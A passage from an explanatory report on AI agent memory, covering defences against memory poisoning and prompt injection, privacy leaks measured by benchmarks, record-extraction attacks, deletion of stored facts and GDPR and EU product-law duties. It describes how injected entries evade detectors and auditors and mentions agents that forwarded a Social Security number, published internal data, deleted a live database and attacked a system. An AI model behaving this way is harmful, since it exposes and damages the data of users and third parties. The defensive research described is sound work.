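One defense is to screen an entry's content before the runtime saves it. Another is to check, at retrieval, how much weight the saved entry deserves now. This second approach is consistent with Microsoft's advice to treat memory as "candidate context, not authoritative truth". Gao and colleagues compared both approaches across their ten models.

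| Defence | All attacks | One false entry | Several plausible entries | Dormant entry | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Check new entries for consistency | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Have a language model judge new entries | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
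| Combine source ranking, a check at writing and a filter for unusual entries | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check stops most single false entries, because the problem is detectable when the agent writes them. It is less effective against the other two kinds. It checks entries one at a time, so it misses a falsehood that exists only in their combination, and a dormant instruction may look like a normal preference. Favouring reliable sources works unusually well against split attacks, probably because they fail unless the agent retrieves all the pieces together.

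These defences reduce the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point, a far smaller drop than that caused by the rules Das and colleagues tested. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since Das and colleagues deliberately included work that depends on remembering outside text. A poorly chosen filter can be worse than none. One that rejected text to which a language model assigned a low probability reduced the share of correct answers to 61.3% and still let 58.6% of attacks succeed.

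Screens are also poor at catching falsehoods that look ordinary. Lin and colleagues report a study by Karunanidhi in which plain false statements passed the content checks. Penalising untrusted sources more heavily restored some accuracy but could also exclude true information from those sources. For the translator, a new client's first email is an untrusted source, but it may contain the only copy of the deadline.

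General defences against prompt injection did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A detector that inspected each email missed 91.6% of the malicious ones. An auditor that compared the agent's actions with the user's request missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% on Claude Code. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside text still stored the false entry in 49.1% of cases.

### Letting the user review entries

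Zhang and colleagues got a much larger improvement by adding a sentence to the user's request that asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. Complete success in conversations fell from 75.0% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Most of this gain came from exposing the attack. The OpenClaw agent still stored the false entry in 67.9% of cases, down from 94.6%, so the user had to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the replies still gave no sign of the attack. The method also doesn't work for a run that ends in "NO_REPLY", because nobody reads a report.

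As with approval requests, the runtime's records are more reliable than the model's report. Microsoft recommends notifying users when the agent creates a memory, showing them which memories influenced an answer, and letting them view, edit and delete entries. Owners of dots cannot review individual memories this way.

Asking users to review every entry would bring back approval fatigue, so it makes more sense to ask only about entries that come from outside text and could affect a message, a payment or a permission. A useful notice would quote the entry beside its source: "Save 'museum prefers four o'clock', from an emailed request for four o'clock this Thursday?" The translator could see at once that a request for one day doesn't establish a general preference.

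### PerMIT's machine-checked guarantees

PerMIT, a system that Jiang and colleagues built, treats only what the user types or confirms as trusted and stores everything else as untrusted. The main agent cannot read untrusted entries and receives only references to them. A second model, which has no tools, can read the entries and find the relevant one. Before the main agent can use an entry, a gate shows a person or another model the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, and that reviewer accepts or refuses the entry.

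The researchers proved two properties and checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step:

- Every value that reaches a sensitive tool, such as the recipient of an email, is either something the user typed or something the gate approved in exactly that form for that tool.
- If two runs differ only in their hidden entries, and the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions, the agent behaves identically in both.

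With these properties, every attack through memory depends on a decision at the gate, but that decision can still be wrong. An approval also covers later uses of the same value with the same tool, whatever the purpose. If the translator approves the museum's address for one message, the agent can send another message there without asking again.

On the Trojan Hippo benchmark, no attack succeeded when a language model made the gate's decisions. At most 10% succeeded even when the gate accepted everything, so much of the protection comes from keeping untrusted text away from the main agent. But each configuration had only 20 cases, and with zero successes in 20 the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. Jiang and colleagues also did not search for attacks designed to deceive the models at the gate.

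The gate's drawback is that it also rejects useful memories. Across four main models and three automatic verifiers, it refused between 8% and 32% of requests in harmless tasks. GPT-5.4 completed an average of 83% of tasks when it checked its own entries, compared with 89% when every gate decision was correct. Kimi K2.5's completion rate fell from 91% to 71% with a small verifier. A human reviewer might reject fewer good entries but would probably miss more bad ones as requests piled up.

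PerMIT can also pool decisions across users. In one configuration, an entry became available without further checks after ten separate approvals. If each honest reviewer catches a bad entry at least 60% of the time, the chance of it getting through is below 0.9% per attempt. That bound weakens when reviewers make the same mistakes, which is likely if their agents all run on the same model.

### Removing a bad entry

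When Gao and colleagues removed the planted entries from the retrieved material, 89% to 96% of corrupted answers became correct again, depending on the kind of attack. The main task in repairing the damage is therefore to find the bad entry, provided that the agent has not already based anything else on it.

Deleting a harmful memory entry may achieve little if the agent has already derived other entries from it. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent turned its experience into reusable procedures over several rounds. Removing the harmful original procedures recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them as well recovered more, though not all.

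The owner can instead roll the whole memory back to a snapshot from before the error. This needs no record of how entries relate to one another, but it also discards every true entry added since the snapshot. Logs of each change allow a more selective repair, but Microsoft warns that these logs take up storage and conflict with the aim of keeping as little personal data as possible.

Removing a false memory destroys less of what an agent knows if the agent keeps many small notes, each with its own source, than if it summarises whole sessions. Ameur and colleagues, also cited in the survey, built a system that removes every entry derived from a deleted source. When the agent had summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and its score on questions about the past fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four turns at a time, the same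 deletion erased 3.8% of them, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

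## Limiting, separating and deleting what the agent remembers about people

An agent's memory of a person can cause harm even if it is true and no attacker planted it. For example, if an assistant has noted that a museum's curator is on sick leave until March, repeating this to the wrong person could harm the curator. Whoever runs an agent therefore also has to decide which true facts about people it should keep, when it may use them and how to delete them.

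### What memory adds to ordinary storage

Before the translator had an assistant, the curator's email sat in the mailbox until someone searched for it. Once the assistant turns the email into a memory, the runtime may load it during any later task, taking the information out of the setting in which the curator shared it. New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from a US policy institute, describes a user who asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. When the user later applies for disability accommodations, the assistant brings up the earlier request in order to recommend insurance coverage, although the user never asked it to connect the two.

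An agent can also infer facts that nobody told it. If the translator's calendar shows a clinic's address every third Tuesday, the assistant may conclude that the translator is having treatment. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has used a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming to update its memory of the user from many conversations. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that the profile rests partly on inferences and that OpenAI acknowledges its summary page may not show everything. Users can't easily correct inferences that the page leaves out. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, imagine an agent that notices its user going to the pub after long days of meetings and starts reserving a table, even though the user is trying to drink less.

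OpenAI says in *Your Year with ChatGPT FAQs* that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks it to. This may prevent a note such as "is having treatment". It is less likely to prevent "never free on the third Tuesday", which looks like a scheduling preference but reveals the same thing to anyone who also knows the clinic's opening hours. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for latent privacy risks of this kind that arise across sessions.

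Finally, an agent stores information about people who never agreed to it. Meta advertises that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. A restriction can suggest an illness or a religion, and the friends mentioned it to their host, not to Meta's agent. Grantham-Philips reports that Meta has said Muse learns about the people its user deals with from public information and from what the user chooses to share. The user has settings for this, but the friends don't and may not know that the entry exists.

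### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed that a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting where it takes place. This test differs from the common approach, which often treats information as either public or private. Five things describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender shares it, such as "in confidence". Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

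Suppose the curator told the translator about the sick leave to explain why the proofs would be late. The assistant could then use the fact in several ways:

| What the assistant does | What changes | Does it fit the norms? |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds the translator not to expect proofs before March | Nothing important, since this was the curator's purpose | Yes |
| Tells the catalogue's printer that the curator is away until March | A new recipient, who learns only of an absence | Probably, because the printer needs the date |
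| Tells the printer that the curator is ill | A new recipient, who learns about the curator's health | No |
| Mentions the illness to another museum that is thinking of hiring the curator | A new recipient and a new purpose, with possible harm to the curator's career | No |

Permission to send mail covers all three messages in which the assistant would use the fact outside the translator's own work. A rule against storing health information would prevent the two violations, but the assistant might no longer expect a delay. A useful rule depends on the task as well as the fact.

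This account is hard to apply mainly because nobody has written the norms down. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an experiment in which 300 ChatGPT users judged descriptions of information flows. Safeguards such as anonymisation affected their judgments more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. The paper's own study asks disabled people how they decide what an assistant with memory should know about their disability. A builder cannot infer such a decision from the type of data, so the person needs a way to express it.

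### How often models disclose the wrong fact

CIMemories, a benchmark that Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models respect contextual integrity. It gives the model invented user profiles, each with more than 100 facts, as its memory. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that the benchmark pairs each profile with tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord, and labels each fact as appropriate or inappropriate to share in each task. The same fact may be essential in one task and inappropriate in another, so a model cannot do well by always withholding the same facts.

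The leading models of 2025 disclosed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld. Leaks accumulated as GPT-5 did more tasks, rising from 0.1% of such facts after one task to 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each prompt five times and counted every fact that leaked at least once, the figure rose to 25.1%. Different facts leaked each time, so a developer who tries each task once will miss most of the leaks. Instructing models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also describes such instructions as causing overly broad refusals.

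Training can make a model leak more or less private information. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had leaked about 26% of protected facts after 48 tasks, but less than 5% when trained with the researchers' method. *Privacy Collapse* reports that training a model to be more helpful can increase leaks. For example, the model may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

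These results come from a small model and from outdated models, so the exact rates don't carry over to today's best assistants. More recent evidence suggests that both the memory software and the model matter. *HEAMS* (November 2026) compared memory systems on 729 communication tasks with 2,110 facts the agent was allowed to share and 1,914 it was not.

| Memory system | Forbidden facts disclosed | Allowed facts included | Helpful results | Helpful results without a leak |
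|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2% | 26.5% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Memory placed in the context window | 50.8% | 96.5% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 50.2% | 84.6% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 45.5% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG | 53.3% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 35.3% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem, recalling only what the task needs | 16.7% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

Memory made the agent far more helpful, but with five of the six memory systems it produced fewer results that were both helpful and free of leaks than it did with no memory. The exception was the version of MilaMem that checks whether a task needs a fact before recalling it. This check more than halved the leaks and reduced helpfulness by less than five percentage points. Even so, the agent disclosed at least one forbidden fact in 31.8% of tasks. The tasks contained an average of 2.6 forbidden facts, and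 a typical email to a printer would probably put fewer at risk.

### Extracting records and mixing up users

The agents in these benchmarks leaked information without being tricked, but an attacker can also question an agent until it reveals what it has stored. Wang, He and colleagues tested this in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) on two agents that used GPT-4o, one for medical records and one for online shopping. Both saved users' questions and retrieved similar ones as examples when a new question arrived. The attacker's messages asked for those examples in an output format that suited the agent's normal work. For instance, the shopping agent could type other users' requests into a shop's search box.

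Each agent held 200 records. With 30 questions, the attacker extracted 50 different records from the medical agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The medical agent retrieved four records at a time and the shopping agent three, so 30 questions could have extracted at most 120 records from the first and 90 from the second.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models refuse some requests of this kind. Refusals don't always protect the information, though. In the Agents of Chaos study, an agent withheld a Social Security number but forwarded the email containing it. A private assistant has no other users' records to reveal, but it does have messages from other people, and anyone who can email the assistant can ask it questions.

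An agent shared by several people can disclose what one of them told it to the wrong person, even without an attacker. A translation agency might run one assistant for ten translators. If one of them tells it that a client pays late, the assistant may mention this to a colleague or include it in a message to the client. Separate stores or an ownership check, which worked in Mudgal and colleagues' tests, address the first leak but not the second, because in the second the assistant retrieves the translator's own entry for that translator and then sends it to the wrong reader.

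Preventing that requires a rule about the audience. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes an audience boundary that works with any model. As its title indicates, the decision about access comes before an entry reaches the context window. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) applies authorization to the whole life of an entry. Deciding early helps because a model cannot disclose text it never received. However, the runtime has to identify who will read the result before the model writes it, which is easy for a reply to the printer but hard for a document that the translator may later forward.

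### Tracing one deletion request

In January the curator asks the translator to delete everything about the illness. The translator agrees and tells the assistant to forget it. By then the fact may exist in nine places:

| Copy | Can the translator see it? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The curator's email | Yes | Deleting it and emptying the trash; the museum keeps its own copy |
| Chats that mention it | Yes, including archived ones | Deleting each chat |
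| The memory note | Yes in ChatGPT and OpenClaw, but not in dots | Deleting the entry, or a request to the provider |
| A summary or profile | Only in part | Deleting or rewriting the summary |
| The search index | Usually not | The memory software, if it deletes the index entry along with the text |
| The context of an open session | In part | Ending the session |
| Logs | On the translator's own machine, but not at a provider | Deleting them, or waiting until the provider does |
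| Backups | Only the translator's own | Letting old backups expire |
| Copies at other services | No | A request to each service |

Deleting only the chat or the note leaves most of these copies in place. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) quotes OpenAI's instruction to ChatGPT users to delete every source that contains the information, including archived chats and the memory summary, and to disconnect any app that may contain it.

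The translator should pause scheduled jobs, then delete the curator's email and the chats, and only then remove the note, the summary and the index entry. If the translator deletes the note first, a background run may read the email again and write a new note. The agent can also recover the information from chats. Rojas quotes OpenAI's warning that if a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may remember information from chats still in the history.

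Asking the assistant to forget a fact also creates a new copy of it, because a message such as "Forget that the curator is ill" stays in the chat history. Meta warns that Meta AI, its general chatbot, may still refer to a deleted detail if the user has recently discussed it. Deleting the entry on a settings page, where one exists, avoids creating another copy.

Some copies of a deleted memory disappear only with time. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's memory says that deletions can take time to spread, and that the company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Backups may last longer, so the translator should keep a list of deletions and repeat them after restoring a backup. The list should identify entries by number, because an instruction like "delete the curator's illness" would itself record the illness.

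The copies at other companies are the hardest to delete. The printer keeps any message the assistant sent. If the translator runs OpenClaw with a commercial model, the model provider has received every request that included the note. Owners who text their dot send those messages through a company called Linq, according to OpenAI's release notes. If a company has already trained a model on the text, deleting the text doesn't change the model. Frazier and Joseph doubt that users can trust companies to delete data from every backup and training set as promised, unless the companies have an enforceable duty to do so.

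The translator can check the copies they can access by searching the stored files and the mailbox for the curator's name. This is more reliable than asking the assistant whether it remembers, since the assistant may fail to retrieve an entry that still exists. The search may also find a derived note such as "expect proofs in March". That note doesn't mention health, and the translator needs it to plan the work, so keeping it seems consistent with both the request and the norms under which the curator shared the news.

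### What users of dots and Muse can control

Each dot starts with the user's ChatGPT memory and then builds its own, so there are two layers of memory to manage. The most detailed documentation covers ChatGPT's memory, and the 30-day periods in it may not apply to dots.

| Question | ChatGPT memory | A dot's own memory | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user delete one entry? | Yes, for saved memories | No | Yes, by telling Muse to "forget" it |
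| What does switching off do? | "Delete and turn off memory" removes what the summary shows | Turning off sharing with ChatGPT separates the two memories | Meta's launch announcement mentions no switch for memory as a whole |
| What stays? | Past chats | What the dot has already received | Message history, until the user deletes it |
| How long do deleted data last? | Up to 30 days in logs of saved memories | Not covered by the ChatGPT periods | The launch announcement gives no period |

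Users can easily confuse what ChatGPT's different controls do. Turning off "Reference chat history", for users who have that setting, schedules information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI also let users lock chats with a PIN, which protects the chats from someone who picks up the user's phone. Locking keeps a chat out of the history and search but does not change how OpenAI stores it or uses it for training (Tronco, 2026, *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*).

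The translator could not use a dot's settings to delete only the information about the curator's illness. OpenAI does accept requests to see, correct or delete personal information, though Grantham-Philips notes that users' rights depend on where they live. Muse's "forget" command is more convenient, but because a model carries it out, the runtime needs to confirm the deletion, for example by listing the entries removed. That list would fit well in the complete record of Muse's actions that Meta promises.

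OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from Team, Enterprise or Education customers. Muse users can also opt out of training, and Meta states that it does not share their conversations or the data on their virtual machines with its advertising systems. Both companies give the training choice to the account holder, so the translator's setting also determines whether the curator's words can be used for training.

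Meta announced in September that it would add a Confidential VM later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. This would keep Meta from reading the stored data, but Muse could still tell the printer about the illness, because the agent has to read a memory to use it.

### Choosing what to keep and what to separate

The surest way to avoid a leak is not to store the fact. The agent can save "no proofs before March" and leave the reason in the email, where it can look if a task requires it. This means an extra search and the loss of some context, and the assistant might send the curator a brisk reminder because its memory doesn't include the illness. Frazier and Joseph also suggest letting users put whole categories, such as health or finance, off limits. In their example of how this could go wrong, a user tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy,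 later asks it to order lunch, and ends up in hospital. Off-limits categories therefore need exceptions for facts that protect someone's safety.

Asking the user before saving each fact would bring back approval fatigue. Frazier and Joseph expect many people to accept everything, as they do with cookie notices. If the agent stored little by default and asked only before saving other people's sensitive information, it would ask fewer questions, but users would have to repeat themselves more often.

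Separate memory stores limit which tasks can use a fact. The translator could have one store for each client and a small common store for information that applies to all of them, such as a preference for keeping mornings free. When the assistant writes to the printer, the runtime would load only the printer's store and the common one, so the assistant would not see the illness recorded in the museum's store and could not disclose it. But the assistant would also miss useful connections, such as the printer's deadline depending on the museum's proofs, unless the translator or the runtime copied that fact into a store it could see. Separation by person works less well for a family assistant, because most family plans involve several people.

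*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* studies a milder form of separation, which groups entries by domain within the text the model receives. Every fact stays available, so this reduces usefulness less than separate stores do. However, the model must still select which facts to disclose, a task that models failed in CIMemories.

Keeping the memory on the user's device reduces the number of companies that hold a full copy and makes the files easier to inspect. The user then has to secure and back up the device, and the memory won't be available to an assistant on another phone or computer. The model provider still receives any text the agent sends to the model. Preventing that requires a local model, which is usually weaker.

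Expiry dates suit facts that have a natural end. The translator would lose nothing if the sick-leave note expired on March 1, because it will probably be false after that date. A fixed limit on every entry would also remove facts the translator still needs. An expiry date has to apply to the summary, the index and the logs as well, or the agent will keep the fact after the note is deleted.

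## Meeting the legal duties

When the curator asked the translator to delete everything about the illness, the translator agreed as a courtesy. If the translator works in the European Union, the law may also require the deletion. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 25, 2018 to almost everyone who handles information about identifiable people for more than household purposes. The UK has a similar version. Neither was written for AI agents, so a team has to work out which duties each feature triggers.

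| Duty under the GDPR | Feature that most often triggers it | Record that shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Settle who is responsible | Permissions, because each connected service may receive data | A map of data flows and a contract with each supplier |
| Have a lawful basis | Permissions, because a mailbox contains other people's messages | The basis for each purpose, with the reasoning |
| Limit purposes and storage | Memory and background execution | A list of purposes, a retention schedule and proof that deletions ran |
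| Assess the impact | All three together | The assessment, or a dated note on why none was necessary |
| Keep the data secure | Permissions | Access settings, test results and update history |
| Answer requests for access and erasure | Memory | The request, the places searched and the reply |
| Restrict significant automated decisions | Background execution, because nobody is present | Who reviewed each decision and what they could change |
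| Report breaches | Background execution, because an error can go unseen for hours | A register of all breaches, including those not reported |

### Binding rules and regulators' advice

The GDPR, court judgments and a regulator's formal decisions are binding. Guidance is advice, but it shows how the authority that investigates complaints is likely to read the law. For the most serious violations, a regulator can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

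Several national authorities addressed agents in 2026. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said it would set out its expectations in a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, with an interim update planned for early 2026. On February 12 the Dutch authority warned people and organisations about OpenClaw and similar experimental systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI*, it advised against installing them on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data. The authority did not ban them, but it pointed out that it can suspend processing and levy fines.

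Spain's authority, the AEPD, followed on February 18 with *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide for organisations. Pliauškaitė calls the AEPD the first European authority to publish such elaborate guidance on the topic in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. In October the AEPD added *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, ten recommendations for individual users. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree on common interpretations, appears to have issued no guidelines on agents. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it opened for consultation in July, cover only the collection of training data.

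The newest intervention came from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU regulator for a number of global technology companies. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on December 4, reported that several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents extracted from private messages. The companies have now committed not to. The Commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR, both for users and for the people who write to them. The statement named no company and is not a formal decision, but the Commission threatened further action where necessary. It also left open whether and how an agent may read private messages to help its user. Future cases are likely to test that question, since the Commission expects more cases involving agents, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant'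 increase in AI-related engagements*.

### Who is responsible, and when personal use is exempt

The GDPR assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An agent cannot be either. The ICO says that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for how they use them.

The AEPD suggests assigning roles by asking what each company's role would be if a person did the same work without an agent. A website where the agent looks up opening hours, without any link to a user, has no data protection role. A language model provider that receives a client's letter to summarise it is a processor. An insurer that receives a patient's bill from a clinic's agent is a controller in its own right, as it would be if a clerk had sent the bill. The AEPD also warns that an agent might accept a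 website's terms or give consent on a user's behalf, which would create a new relationship that nobody chose.

A controller needs a contract with each processor that limits what the processor may do with the data. The translator is the controller for the museum's correspondence, so she or he needs such a contract with the assistant's provider. Consumer subscriptions often lack one, because the provider treats the subscriber as a private individual and acts as a controller itself. The translator should therefore check the terms before connecting work mail. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) summarises the AEPD's advice for employees, who should use only the assistants their organisation has authorised and never connect work email to a personal AI account.

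The GDPR exempts a person's purely personal or household activity. Someone whose agent only plans family dinners has no duties as a controller, even if it stores the guests' allergies. The exemption doesn't cover freelance work or the company that supplies the agent. In the *Lindqvist* case (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a private individual lost the exemption by publishing other people's details on an open website. Someone whose agent posts publicly could lose it the same way. Even when the exemption applies, other laws still do, and the AEPD reminds users that they may be responsible for actions they allowed their agent to take.

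### Lawful basis, purpose and storage

Every use of personal data needs one of six lawful bases. Clicking "allow" on a mailbox gives the translator's permission, but not that of the people who wrote the messages in it. A contract with the museum doesn't cover the curator's data either, because the curator is an employee, not a party to the contract. The translator will usually have to rely on legitimate interests. The aim must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and a balancing test must show that the other person's interests do not outweigh it. Arranging a call about the catalogue should pass easily, but searching five years of the curator's mail for personal habits probably would not.

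Health data need an additional justification under Article 9, such as explicit consent. The translator is unlikely to have one for storing the curator's illness, so there is a legal reason to save only "no proofs before March". The ICO notes that an agent may infer such information even when its task doesn't involve any, and asks organisations to assess this possibility in advance and either justify the inference or restrict it technically.

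Adding an agent does not always require a new legal basis. If the agent replaces a clerk who booked travel through the same services, the AEPD considers the processing unchanged. But agents often collect more data than a clerk would. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. Downloading the list exposes every guest, which could be avoided by asking the organiser about that one name.

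Background execution is harder to reconcile with purpose limitation, the rule that controllers collect data for specified purposes. An agent that searches for unrequested ways to help has a very open purpose. Checking new client mail for deadlines could be a specified purpose, but being helpful is too broad to count as one. The ICO warns against purposes broad enough to cover anything an agent might do, and against giving it access to information that might be useful one day. Some of the people it consulted objected that an agent needs wide context to learn and perform well. Others proposed expanding access gradually as the system proves reliable. Gradual access is easier to defend because each extension comes with a recorded reason.

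Memory raises the same problem over time. A customer-service agent might store past complaints to improve its answers, then load one customer's details while serving another. The AEPD asks controllers to consider whether the memory needs those personal details. People whose data the agent uses are entitled to know who receives the data and how long it is kept, or how the controller decides how long to keep it. If the controller got the data from someone else, the GDPR normally allows at most a month to inform the people it concerns. For the translator, a line in the standard email footer and a short privacy notice would cover most clients.

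### Impact assessment and security

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk to people. The AEPD does not think every agent requires one. The need depends on the task, so the same agent might need an assessment to sort patients' letters but not to collect trade news. If a task already has an assessment, the organisation should review it when an agent takes over.

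The AEPD offers a quick security test called the Rule of 2, which engineers first developed for web browsers. An agent should never combine all three of the following without human supervision:

- processing content from uncontrolled sources, such as incoming email
- access to sensitive information
- the ability to take automatic actions.

The translator's assistant does all three if it can answer mail on its own, and the AEPD would not permit that configuration. Requiring approval for each message removes the third. The AEPD also counts changing the agent's long-term memory as an action, so an agent with read-only access to apps can still break the rule if it saves notes while reading strangers' mail. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for cybersecurity, so an agent that follows it may still collect too much data or act on false information.

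The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk rather than particular controls, so a regulator will ask what the controller knew and why it chose its measures. After the Dutch warning, an organisation that runs OpenClaw on a computer full of client files would need to justify that choice well. The ICO adds that employees who experiment with agents can quickly start processing data in ways unknown to the data protection officer, who monitors compliance. Some of these agents exist only for a single task, so the organisation needs a rule on who may start one as well as a list of those already running.

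### Access, erasure and automated decisions

People can ask a controller for a copy of their data, for corrections and, in some cases, for erasure. The controller normally has one month to respond. These rights cover the agent's memory and may also cover its logs. The AEPD points out that a justified access request could even include prompts employees typed, if they concern the person asking. It expects controllers to choose systems that let them answer such requests from the start.

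Correcting an error can take more than deleting one entry. The ICO describes a lettings company whose agent judges a prospective tenant on false information. If the agent gathered data from many sources and drew its own conclusions, the company may struggle to find the original error and everything that depends on it. Recording the source of each entry therefore helps with legal requests as well as with memory poisoning.

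Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a tenant or rejecting a job applicant usually has such effects. The article could also apply when a translation agency's agent stops offering work to a freelancer after one late delivery. The AEPD gives sorting industry events by employees' interests as an example of a decision the article does not cover. Decisions that it does cover are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and in most cases the person can demand human review.

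Having a person nominally approve an agent's decisions does not avoid Article 22. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Similar reasoning applies when a manager approves fifty of an agent's rejections in five minutes. The record should show that the reviewer had the relevant facts, the authority to disagree and enough time to use it. A log showing that the reviewer sometimes overruled the agent is better evidence than a policy document. The UK has relaxed its version of the rule, but people there can still contest a significant automated decision and ask for a person to intervene.

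### Breach notice within 72 hours

A personal data breach includes accidental loss, alteration or disclosure as well as theft. An agent causes one if it emails a client list to the wrong person or deletes the only copy of customers' bookings. The controller must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay.

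Suppose the assistant sends the list at eleven on a Friday night and the translator discovers this at nine on Monday morning. The deadline is then nine on Thursday morning. But a regulator may ask why nobody noticed for two and a half days, because the duty to keep data secure includes being able to detect such errors. Anyone who lets an agent work over a weekend should set up an alert that reaches a person when the agent sends files outside the organisation.

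An agent can cause a breach without an attacker. In *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, Olejnik describes an OpenClaw agent that apparently had access to a cybersecurity firm's internal platform and published an assessment based on the platform's content on Olejnik's public website. The assessment was good and cited its source correctly. It would count as a breach under the GDPR only if the content included personal data.

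Attackers also use AI agents. The AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, from September 2026, announced the first notification of a personal data breach caused by an AI agent's attack. According to the victim's notification, which the AEPD had yet to analyse, the agent logged in to an organisation's system, searched for weaknesses on its own, altered personal data and opened invoices. The AEPD cautioned that one case does not establish a trend.

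### EU product law

Privacy law regulates how personal data is handled, so its duties often fall on whoever uses an agent, while product law mainly binds the companies that make or sell the agent.

| Law | Date | Whom it binds | Effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, transparency rule | August 2, 2026 | Providers of AI systems that deal directly with people | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
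| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules | September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | They must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| Product Liability Directive | December 9, 2026 | EU countries, which must adopt it in national law; then manufacturers and some importers and sellers | People can claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving negligence |
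| Cyber Resilience Act, other main duties | December 11, 2027 | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | Products need secure design and security updates |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. All three reports go to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. If the same event exposed personal data, the controller sends a separate notice to the privacy regulator. The reporting rules also cover products that were already on sale.

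The Act applies to an app and to any of the maker's remote servers that the app cannot work without. It usually doesn't cover a service that runs entirely in a browser. Volunteers who publish code without any commercial activity have none of a manufacturer's duties, and foundations that support open-source software have lighter duties than manufacturers. It is unclear whether a successful prompt injection counts as an exploited vulnerability. The definition covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include prompt injection, but manufacturers could hardly report every malicious instruction that a model followed. The case for reporting is much stronger when a repeatable attack lets outsiders extract mail from many users.

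The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, while older ones stay under the previous law unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply security updates. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, including injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to private property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally.

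Under such rules, a person whose agent deleted family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them, but PocketOS, the company whose live database a coding agent deleted, could not recover such costs. Matt Robb could not claim merely because Muse disclosed his address, since the directive excludes privacy violations and purely financial losses unless they also cause a harm it covers. He would have had to rely on privacy or contract law.

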